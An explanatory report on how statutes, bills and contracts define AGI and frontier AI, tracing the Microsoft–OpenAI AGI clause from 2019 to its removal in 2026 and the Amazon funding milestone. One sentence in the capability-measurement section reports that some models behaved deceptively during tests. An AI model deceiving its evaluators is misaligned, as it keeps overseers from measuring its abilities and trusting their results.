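# How Laws and Contracts Define AGI, and What Depends on the Wording

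## What a legal definition of advanced AI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The term began as the name of a research goal, and for years its exact meaning had few practical consequences. Lawyers and legislators have since written AGI and related terms, such as "frontier model" and "general-purpose AI model", into contracts, bills, statutes and executive orders. A company may now have to report to a regulator, lose access to a partner's technology or face a fine because software fits a definition.

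### The technical vocabulary

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving "system" for the model plus whatever surrounds it, including at least an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines a model, such as GPT-4, with a chat window and safety filters.

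Courts and regulators already struggle with the boundary between an AI model and the system built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the personal data may have remained embedded in the model.

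Training sets a model's parameters. For a language model, developers feed in huge quantities of text, have the model predict the next word fragment, and adjust the parameters after each error. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialized body of data. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of hundreds of math problems that its makers kept unpublished so that the answers could not have appeared in a model's training data.

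A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Developers measure the computation, or "compute", used in a training run by the total number of FLOP, not the number per second. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to perform 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The largest training runs probably passed that total in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

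### Four questions and one invented clause

Anyone who drafts a definition of advanced AI has to settle what thing it covers, what fact brings it into play (the trigger), who decides that the fact has occurred, and what then follows. Take an invented clause:

> A company that trains an AI model able to do most office work as well as a trained clerk must notify the Minister within thirty days.

The definition covers a model, though the duty falls on a company. Suppose the model writes clumsy letters on its own, but does a clerk's job well once engineers connect it to a calendar, an email account and a program that checks its drafts. The whole system fits the definition but the model alone arguably does not, so the company could plausibly say that it never trained such a model.

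The trigger is an ability, and whether a model has it depends almost entirely on what "most" means. It could mean most of the tasks on a list, most of the hours in a clerk's week or most of the wages employers pay for office work, and a model might meet the definition under one reading but not another.

The clause doesn't name anyone to decide whether a model meets the definition. In practice the company would decide first, since it holds the model, and a court might disagree years later. A drafter could instead give the decision to a regulator, a panel of experts or, in a contract, one party's board. This choice has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from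 the policy organization Aspen Digital, conclude that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. That goes a little far, because a statute can still expressly authorize an agency to set a threshold, though the agency can no longer count on judges to accept its reading of a vague word.

Here, the consequence of meeting the definition is a letter to a minister, and few companies would go to court over that. If the consequence were a ban and a prison term, companies would have reason to sue over any vague wording in the definition.

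### Too wide and too narrow

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things its drafters had no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it leaves out things they did have reason to regulate. The invented clause is both, because it covers a cheap, harmless model that is good at paperwork and leaves out one that can help design a pathogen but cannot manage an appointment diary.

Drafters make both mistakes often. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025), a survey in the Wayne Law Review, examined one hundred laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and sorted the words of each definition by hand. Thirty-two do not define AI at all. A quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. Some texts, for example, cover any "engineered" system, which would include a sundial because "engineered"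 means built on scientific principles and a sundial relies on astronomy.

These figures should be read with care. Weitzel collected the documents from news reports, tracking services and law-firm alerts, and did not aim for a complete list. Many are strategies or declarations that impose no duties, so loose wording does little harm. Weitzel also reads some of the documents more strictly than a court would. For example, a recital to the EU's AI Act excludes systems that merely calculate formulas, and Weitzel objects that all computing is calculation. But the recital covers only calculation that people would otherwise do by hand and fully understand, so it excludes a calculator but not a language model.

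The survey's criticism still applies to AGI. In OpenAI's charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Weitzel points out that by 1901 machines had taken over most of the work that was valuable in 1700. The autonomy requirement rules out the steel plow, but the charter does not specify which year's work counts.

Because no wording fits exactly, Weitzel advises drafters to decide whether covering too much or too little would be the more acceptable error. A law on autonomous weapons should err toward covering too much, because developers could design around a narrow definition. A telemarketing law can miss a few cases if covering them would impose compliance costs on every maker of phone apps. A precise definition can also become outdated. A law on abusive images that named the dominant image-generating technique of 2018 would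 have missed the one that had replaced it by 2024.

### Capability or a proxy for it

Drafters usually care about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into a network or replace a profession. A legal trigger based on such a capability stays close to the law's purpose, but someone has to measure the capability, and AI models have uneven abilities. GPT-4 scored in the 89th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but also answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Anyone judging it by that mistake would have badly underrated it. A company may also test too little before release, because it is in a hurry or wants to avoid regulation, and researchers have found some models behaving deceptively during tests.

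Many drafters define AI by comparing it with humans, and 36 of Weitzel's hundred texts describe AI as imitating people in some way. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticizes this habit in official texts, including Singapore's and New South Wales's, and argues that a language model predicts fragments of text and does not deliberate. Weitzel's objection, that resemblance to a person is a poor guide to power, is more useful to a regulator, since a machine can be dangerous whether or not it deliberates. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose whole script fitted on a page and a half, persuaded many users that it was intelligent. Weitzel does accept human level as a minimum threshold, because a rule for systems at or above it would at least cover the superhuman ones.

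The alternative is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for capability, such as training compute, training cost, revenue or the number of users. If the invented clause said "using more than 10^26 FLOP" instead of referring to a trained clerk, there would be no argument over "most", and the company could work out before training started whether the clause would apply. The EU had already used such a proxy for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million users a month.

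Proxies become outdated, however. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law's measure stops tracking what the law was meant to control. In the 1990s, US export rules set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to raise the threshold six times within a decade.

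A cost threshold can become outdated even faster. In September 2024 California's legislature finished a bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Within four months the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that beat several of the leading ones on some tests, and put its training cost at about $5.5 million. Some observers doubted the figure, and outsiders can rarely check such figures, which is another weakness of using cost as a trigger. Compute thresholds have a different weakness, because a count of training FLOP leaves out computation done at inference, after the user has asked a question. OpenAI's o1 model, also from 2024, gained much of its ability from that computation.

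### Where the terms came from

The term "AGI" spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. They were not writing a legal definition. In the 2024 Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research.

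Common definitions of AGI have since dropped physical work, as robots continued to struggle with tasks like doing laundry and opening doors. The term came to cover mental tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A contract that uses the term without defining it leaves unclear which version the parties meant. Courts in many countries would look for the ordinary meaning, which, Maas warns, may not be the one specialists use.

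The newer terms came from the policy debates of 2021 to 2023 or soon entered them. Researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. "General-purpose AI" became a legal category in the EU's AI Act after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when negotiators were working from a framework designed for single-purpose tools. "Frontier AI" was the theme of the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety.

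The terms for advanced AI overlap but don't mean the same thing. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's term "general-purpose AI model" means largely the same as "foundation model", while "frontier" refers only to the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for both models and systems, which the EU treats separately.

### How definitions travel from law to law

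Drafters usually borrow from existing definitions. In interviews with legislative staff, Adams and colleagues repeatedly found the same phrases in laws with quite different aims. They trace nearly every legal definition of AI to one of four sources: the US defense authorization act of 2018; a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards; a 2019 US bill on automated decisions; and the EU's AI Act.

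A definition that suits one purpose can fail at another. The US Defense Department used the 2018 definition for planning and budgeting, where its breadth was useful. It consists of five overlapping descriptions, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". In a regulation, wording that broad would also cover ordinary software. Congress adopted a different definition for the whole government in its 2020 session, but a 2022 statute and a 2025 White House memorandum still refer to the 2018 one.

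The replacement is also out of date. It follows the OECD's 2019 text almost word for word, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD changed in 2023 to "explicit or implicit objectives". Colorado then copied the new phrase into its own AI law. The handbook's contributors disagree on whether Congress should do the same. Nathan Walker urges it to align with the new text. Margaret Mitchell thinks the new text is worse, because it no longer mentions the human developers and doesn't make clear what an implicit objective is.

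The definition has been copied repeatedly, and the versions from Congress, the EU and Colorado all still require that a system's output influence, or be able to influence, a real or virtual environment. The only kind of machine Weitzel could think of that would fail this test is one that does not work.

Copying has also left gaps in the definitions that newer laws rely on. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms against 43 for "AI model", although the rules on general-purpose and frontier AI attach their duties mainly to models. Many legislatures outside the countries that build the strongest models have not defined the newer categories. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments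 it maps leave general-purpose AI undefined, and the definitions that do exist are mostly in guidance and strategy papers.

Leaving AI undefined can be a sensible choice. In the web edition of the Aspen handbook, Garcia, Tursman and colleagues recommend that legislators consider regulating the harm directly, such as discrimination, deception or an unsafe product, and leave the technology out of the text. But when the technology itself is the subject, as in a bill to ban superintelligence or a contract that changes a partner's rights when AGI arrives, the text needs a definition to work.

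## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

The best-known contract of this kind was between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Since 2019 Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. In return it received a license to use OpenAI's models in its own products, a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI's business as a customer of its cloud-computing service, Azure. Under the AGI clause, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI built AGI.

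The companies rewrote the clause in 2023 and again in October 2025, and in April 2026 they announced terms in which AGI plays no part. The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The public knows the 2023 version only through journalists. For the 2025 and 2026 deals, the companies published short summaries but not the contract text.

### 2019: the board decides

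OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its April 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and contains the definition that Weitzel criticized, under which AGI has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money, with capped returns for investors. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI promised anything above it to the nonprofit.

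Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said that selling a product was the obvious way to pay for computing power but would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, saw no conflict with the company's ideals. He argued in Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license any given technology, and that the income would pay for the work on AGI.

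The 36-page contract defines AGI, in nearly the charter's words, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a post from The Verge's coverage of the Musk trial. According to a passage from OpenAI's website quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, OpenAI's board "determines when we've attained AGI", and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms did not cover an AGI system.

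Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* said in September 2025 that Microsoft's existing licenses would end when the board announced AGI. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the Musk case, reported that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off only from future models. OpenAI's own wording fits GeekWire's account better, since it excluded "such a system" but not older technology. Even on that reading, Microsoft would have had to sell products built on aging models while OpenAI sold the new ones.

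Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, as one of its executives later testified, "zero voting rights". But the 2019 partnership agreement required investors to approve "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, and weighted their votes by the money they had put in. Microsoft had put in 85 percent, which gave it a veto. GeekWire's account doesn't suggest that declaring AGI was a Major Decision, so Microsoft apparently could not block a declaration, though it could block other things OpenAI wanted. It could also have sued. American courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, but bad faith would have been hard to prove because the definition was so loose.

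OpenAI's charter makes plain why it wanted the clause, since a technology meant to benefit everyone shouldn't fall under one investor's license. Microsoft accepted the clause because few people there expected it to matter. The Information reported that industry insiders in 2019 regarded AGI as a fantasy, and that Microsoft's executives had few reservations. They had more immediate worries, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that June that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the significant revenue to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure. She was unimpressed by the cap on investors' profits, which she noted was larger than the value of 90 percent of public companies.

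### Testing the wording

The contract's definition of AGI, at least as The Verge's post quotes it, doesn't specify how to count work and, like the charter, leaves out the year of the comparison. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $100,000 each, and an AI system outperforms every clerk but no engineer. Counted by workers, the system outperforms humans at 60 percent of the work, and OpenAI's board could declare AGI. Counted by wages, it outperforms them at about 38 percent ($2.4 million out of $6.4 million), and Microsoft could object. If the clerks all retrained as engineers, the same system would no longer outperform humans at any work that employers pay humans to do.

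"Work" is also a loose word, since it seems to include jobs like nursing and plumbing. People who restate the definition often narrow it without saying so. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a similar definition for AGI in general, though it adds that definitions vary. Counting only cognitive tasks lowers the bar, and so does accepting performance that merely equals a human's. A company that builds software but few robots could plausibly reach human level at office work long before its systems outperform people at most paid work of every kind.

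It is hard to establish that a system can "outperform" humans. In early 2026, Reuters asked in *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* whether anyone could measure this without putting a system to work in the real world, and what would happen if law or ethics slowed its use. A system might diagnose illness better than doctors do in trials but have no permission to practice. It would outperform doctors if the test is what it can do, but not if the test is what it actually does. The contract also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average worker or a good one, or how to weigh a system that is worse but a thousand times cheaper.

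Even the small change from "systems" in the charter to "a system" in the contract could matter. If OpenAI had one model that wrote software, another that handled legal work and a third that did accounts, the three together might satisfy the charter, but Microsoft's lawyers would argue that no single one of them satisfied the contract.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which outside investors take on part of an insurer's risk from hurricanes or floods. Early bonds described the triggering disaster vaguely, and one reinsurer fought its bondholders for five years over what a 2008 hurricane had triggered. Later bonds rely on facts that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a set date. In both cases, a measurement or an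 outside authority's decision triggers the payment. No instrument measures AGI, and the 2019 agreement left the decision to OpenAI, which would gain from declaring that AGI had been reached.

### 2023: the ability to earn about $100 billion

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023 under an agreement that neither company published. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reproduces the passage defining AGI. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that Microsoft and the other early investors could receive under their caps. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion. WIRED reported in June 2025 that the contract called this profit-based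 test "sufficient AGI".

The $100 billion figure comes from the caps on investors' returns. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the Musk trial, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. If the memo and the investor documents counted returns the same way, nearly all of the $100 billion was Microsoft's. In that case, the test makes sense as protection for Microsoft, because OpenAI could not invoke it until its technology was good enough to earn Microsoft its full return. A footnote in the memo described a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years. A trigger tied to the maximum return would presumably have risen with it.

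The investor documents required only the "ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI could meet the definition while making heavy losses. It might, for example, have a system that could do the bookkeeping for half the world's companies but keep it in the laboratory for safety reasons, or sell it at cost. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* instead described a requirement that the systems "generate" the money. It concluded that AGI could be many years off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That conclusion follows only if the profits must already exist.

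The 2023 test put a number on the definition of AGI but left much open to dispute. An accountant can check past profits, but to show that a system *could* earn $100 billion, OpenAI would need to forecast prices, costs, customers and competitors, and Microsoft could commission its own forecast with a different answer. The reported wording also sets no deadline for earning the total, so a modest product could get there given enough time. Even past profits would be a poor sign of human-level ability, because a chatbot could earn a fortune from advertising without being able to replace anyone.

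The two tests also differed in who had to agree. According to WIRED, OpenAI's board could still declare on its own that it had reached AGI as the charter defines it, but a finding of sufficient AGI needed Microsoft's approval. But The Information reported that OpenAI would reach AGI "only" when it met the profit test. If that test applied to every declaration, Microsoft had gained a veto over the whole clause; if it was a separate route, the board kept the power to declare AGI alone, which Microsoft feared. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever technology OpenAI developed by 2030 in either case. Outsiders cannot tell which version is right without seeing the contract.

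### 2025: Microsoft uses its veto

In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that its access to OpenAI's technology, its revenue-sharing arrangements and its exclusive hold on OpenAI's API would continue "for the duration of our contract through 2030". An API is the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would give up its capped-profit structure, and it needed Microsoft's approval to do so. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of 2025.

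Microsoft could not block the AGI clause directly, but it could now withhold its approval. By June it was doing so because it wanted the clause removed, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. There were rumors that OpenAI might take legal action against Microsoft over anti-competitive behavior.

Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early by picking a high-performing model and calling it AGI, according to Nolan. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, believed the company was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Microsoft also knew that OpenAI's board could act suddenly, having learned of Altman's firing in November 2023 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had been "taking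 a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had wanted to be sure of its access to the technology.

In a February 2025 podcast, Nadella objected to companies declaring for themselves that they had reached AGI. He dismissed such claims as senseless benchmark hacking, meaning the pursuit of test scores for their own sake, and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing by 10 percent. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since Microsoft kept its rights until AGI arrived. Growth of 10 percent would also be a bad contract term, because it could come years after the technology or never. But he was right that a company shouldn't certify an event that frees it from its obligations, and Microsoft and OpenAI partly addressed this problem in their next agreement.

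The clause was most useful to OpenAI as a threat. Invoking it would have meant a lawsuit with Microsoft, its largest investor and a major supplier of its computing power. The longer OpenAI kept up the threat, the longer Microsoft could delay a restructuring that OpenAI needed to raise money. Altman had also become less enthusiastic about the word, and in August he called AGI "not a super useful term".

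### October 2025: OpenAI declares, a panel verifies

The companies settled on October 28, 2025. Microsoft approved the restructuring and received a stake of about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the declaration. The summary published by OpenAI (2025) gives different end points for different rights:

| Right or restriction | How long it lasted |
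|---|---|
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period |
| Exclusive license, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's API through Azure | "Until" AGI |
| Access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| License to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
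| Compute thresholds on AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declared AGI |

Under this wording, AGI could exist before OpenAI declared it, and OpenAI could declare it before the panel verified it. If the panel had taken six months to agree with a declaration, the compute thresholds would have lapsed when OpenAI made the declaration and the revenue share six months later. Exclusivity could have ended at either point, because the summary says only that it lasted until AGI.

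Microsoft's biggest gain was the license to models and products. The 2019 terms had excluded only AGI systems, and the new terms gave Microsoft rights to those through 2032. A declaration of AGI could still end its rights to the research methods, which OpenAI described as the confidential techniques used in developing models. OpenAI included models meant only for internal use or research in this category, but excluded model architecture, model weights (the trained parameters) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft kept its rights to those.

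A declaration would now mainly have affected money and exclusivity. Reuters put the revenue share at about 20 percent. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so a verified declaration would have saved it at least $4 billion a year, and more as sales grew. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early, especially with a possible stock-market listing ahead, but the panel had to verify the declaration first.

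Neither company published anything about how the panel would work. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that they had not named its members or criteria, or defined AGI. Altman and Nadella gave neither a definition nor a timeline in a joint podcast. OpenAI declined to give The Verge further details of the panel, and The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* also quotes Altman calling the term "hugely overloaded". The panel's membership matters because it could deadlock if each company picked half the members. Because the summary gave only OpenAI the power to declare AGI, Microsoft apparently had no way to bring the question to the panel. GeekWire's account has the panel making the declaration, but in OpenAI's summary the panel only checks one.

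When asked about their goal, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, named a target other than AGI. They said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came, The Decoder reported. That may be a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it would have given a panel no definition to apply.

The restructuring also made the profit test harder to apply, because it removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The 2023 test, as The Information reported it, based its threshold on the maximum that early investors could earn. Without the caps, the test had no threshold unless the companies had written the $100 billion figure into the contract or replaced the test.

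The October terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but its models would be "subject to compute thresholds" if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted this. Nine days later, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had a new team working on what it called "humanist superintelligence".

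This seems to mean that Microsoft could learn from OpenAI's methods but could not use them to train a model above a certain size. OpenAI's summary gives no figure and describes the thresholds only as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". It isn't clear whether "size" means total training compute or the number of chips working together. A company could get around a limit on chips by training on fewer of them for longer, but this would not get around a limit on total compute. The thresholds would also have become more restrictive in practice as leading models grew. Here the companies chose a proxy that Microsoft's engineers could check before a training run began, while the term that governed billions of dollars in payments still depended on a judgment about human-level ability.

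### 2026: a clause with nothing left to trigger

Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", adding that people had barely noticed and the world had not changed much, according to Reuters. Under the 2019 terms, a similar view from the board could have ended Microsoft's access to the new models. Altman's remark had no such effect because it was not a formal declaration, and the panel would have had to agree with any declaration.

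On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding from investors that included Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed, including the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). Neither this statement nor the October summary includes the definition, so readers could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the profit test or both.

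The clause lasted two more months. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

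They are almost certainly right about the money, the license and the exclusivity. But the announced April terms do not cover research methods, the panel or the compute thresholds. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to research methods would have ended early if the panel verified AGI. The companies may have deleted all three provisions, or some may remain in the contract. If the October term on research methods survives, a verified declaration before the end of 2030 would still end that access early, though Microsoft would lose far less than it would have before.

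The immediate cause of the change seems to have been OpenAI's wish to offer its products through Amazon's cloud, rather than AGI. Microsoft was concerned that this could violate the Azure contract, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms in person. Exclusivity was one of the main rights that AGI would have ended, and once it was gone, a fixed date could determine when the remaining rights ended.

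OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, in return for a limit on the total, reportedly $38 billion. At a 20 percent revenue share, it would reach that limit after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft gave up the prospect of unlimited payments in return for income that no board or panel could cut short. The change also made OpenAI's shares easier to value, because the payments no longer depended on an undefined event. Altman had already told CNBC after the February funding round that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that ended when AGI arrived.

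The April terms also abandoned OpenAI's 2019 purpose for the clause, which was to deny Microsoft access to AGI. If OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032, Microsoft's license appears to cover it like any other model.

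## Other deals, charters and lawsuits that turn on AGI

Two months before OpenAI and Microsoft announced terms that left out AGI, OpenAI signed a deal that may have required Amazon to provide $35 billion if AGI was reached. Under OpenAI's earlier terms with Microsoft, reaching AGI would instead have ended some of Microsoft's rights.

### Amazon's $35 billion and a redacted event

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with the first $15 billion due on March 31. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies must file after a major event, Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time. It had to buy all of them if OpenAI listed on a US stock market or met "specified milestones". The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

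The contract, filed by Amazon as *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event". Asterisks replace the definition, but the procedure is public. OpenAI had two business days after the event to send a notice, and Amazon had to buy the shares five business days after receiving it. The public text doesn't mention a panel or an outside certifier, though the redacted definition could. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether the event had occurred, and Amazon would have had a week after the notice to pay or find grounds to refuse.

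Two days before the signing, The Information reported that the $35 billion depended on a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. Sharma summarized that report for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* and noted that the two companies were still negotiating. The Financial Times later reported the AGI condition too, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

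Altman's answer to CNBC on the day of the signing is compatible with the press reports of a payment due at AGI, though it seemed to deny them. Asked whether any of the new transactions had "AGI term limits", he spoke of no longer doing deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", according to CNBC's transcript, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). GeekWire took this as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but a payment can fall due at AGI without the deal stopping there. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said only that the money would come "when certain milestones are met".

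The reports are probably right, at least in part. The Information correctly reported the amounts and the listing trigger before anyone signed, which makes its account of the other trigger more credible. Still, the milestone could have changed in the last two days of negotiation, and Amazon's notice uses the plural, "milestones". That trigger may have been a list of technical or commercial targets that people close to the deal called AGI for short.

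Dividing the $35 billion by the number of shares gives a fixed price of about $688 each. If OpenAI built something that everyone recognized as AGI, its shares would presumably be worth far more than that, and Amazon would want to buy them without being forced. An AGI trigger would therefore matter mostly if OpenAI believed it had reached the milestone and Amazon, or the market, did not.

### How the money was released

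Amazon finished paying by the end of July 2026, and apparently neither trigger had occurred. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's July 31 filing. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it paid.

According to Financial Times reporting relayed in Chinese by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, Amazon agreed to put in the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered suing over the Amazon partnership, and the new terms removed that risk. The size of the payments fits this account. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, so a first instalment of $13.7 billion looks like a voluntary purchase.

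Amazon's obligation ended under the contract's terms once it had paid in full. Nobody will now test the redacted definition, just as nobody tested the one in the Microsoft agreement.

### What a secret milestone means for outside investors

US securities rules let a company black out parts of a contract it files if it treats those parts as private and they are not material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Amazon relied on that rule, judging the event that could force it to pay $35 billion to be immaterial even though it had filed the contract as a "material definitive agreement". That judgment is defensible from the standpoint of Amazon's shareholders, since $35 billion was little more than 1 percent of the company's value of about $2.8 trillion.

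Investors in OpenAI had more at stake, because nearly a third of the $110 billion funding round it announced depended on a stock market listing, a secret event or Amazon choosing to invest anyway. Calcbench concluded that without a listing or AGI, Amazon owed only $15 billion. To estimate how long OpenAI's cash would last, outsiders had to guess how likely the secret event was without knowing what it was.

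The contract's definition of "Specified Event" is also redacted. The surrounding clauses suggest that such an event would have suspended Amazon's obligation until the event ended. Readers therefore could not tell what would start or suspend the obligation.

Secrecy would also have made it hard for outsiders to recognize a real milestone. If OpenAI had sent a notice in June, Amazon's next quarterly report would have shown a payment, but it would also have shown one if Amazon had simply chosen to buy. The contract would have let OpenAI claim in a private email that it had built AGI, even though that claim would matter a great deal to its competitors, customers and regulators.

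### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It plans to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

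This trigger depends on a forecast, which OpenAI would have to make without seeing the rival's unreleased models. Suppose it put the rival's chance at 55 percent and its own at 60 percent. The rival would pass the suggested threshold, but arguably wouldn't be close to building AGI "before" OpenAI, so the promise may not apply. Two companies that both expect to win could each make this promise sincerely and never act on it. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned, which people rarely believe of their competitors.

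It is hard to see who could enforce the promise. A rival laboratory has no contract with OpenAI. It could argue that it reasonably relied on the promise and lost money as a result, but few laboratories would plan their business around a competitor agreeing to stop competing. The phrase "might be" makes the two-year test an example, so OpenAI could choose a different test. An agreement between rivals to stop competing can also break US antitrust law, so lawyers on both sides would probably want the government's approval before signing one.

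The attorneys general of California and Delaware have better standing than anyone else, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit foundation still controls OpenAI. They could cite the charter as evidence of the charity's purpose, but it would be harder to persuade a judge to order a company to help its competitor. The promise has more force as a public standard that employees and critics can use to judge OpenAI's conduct.

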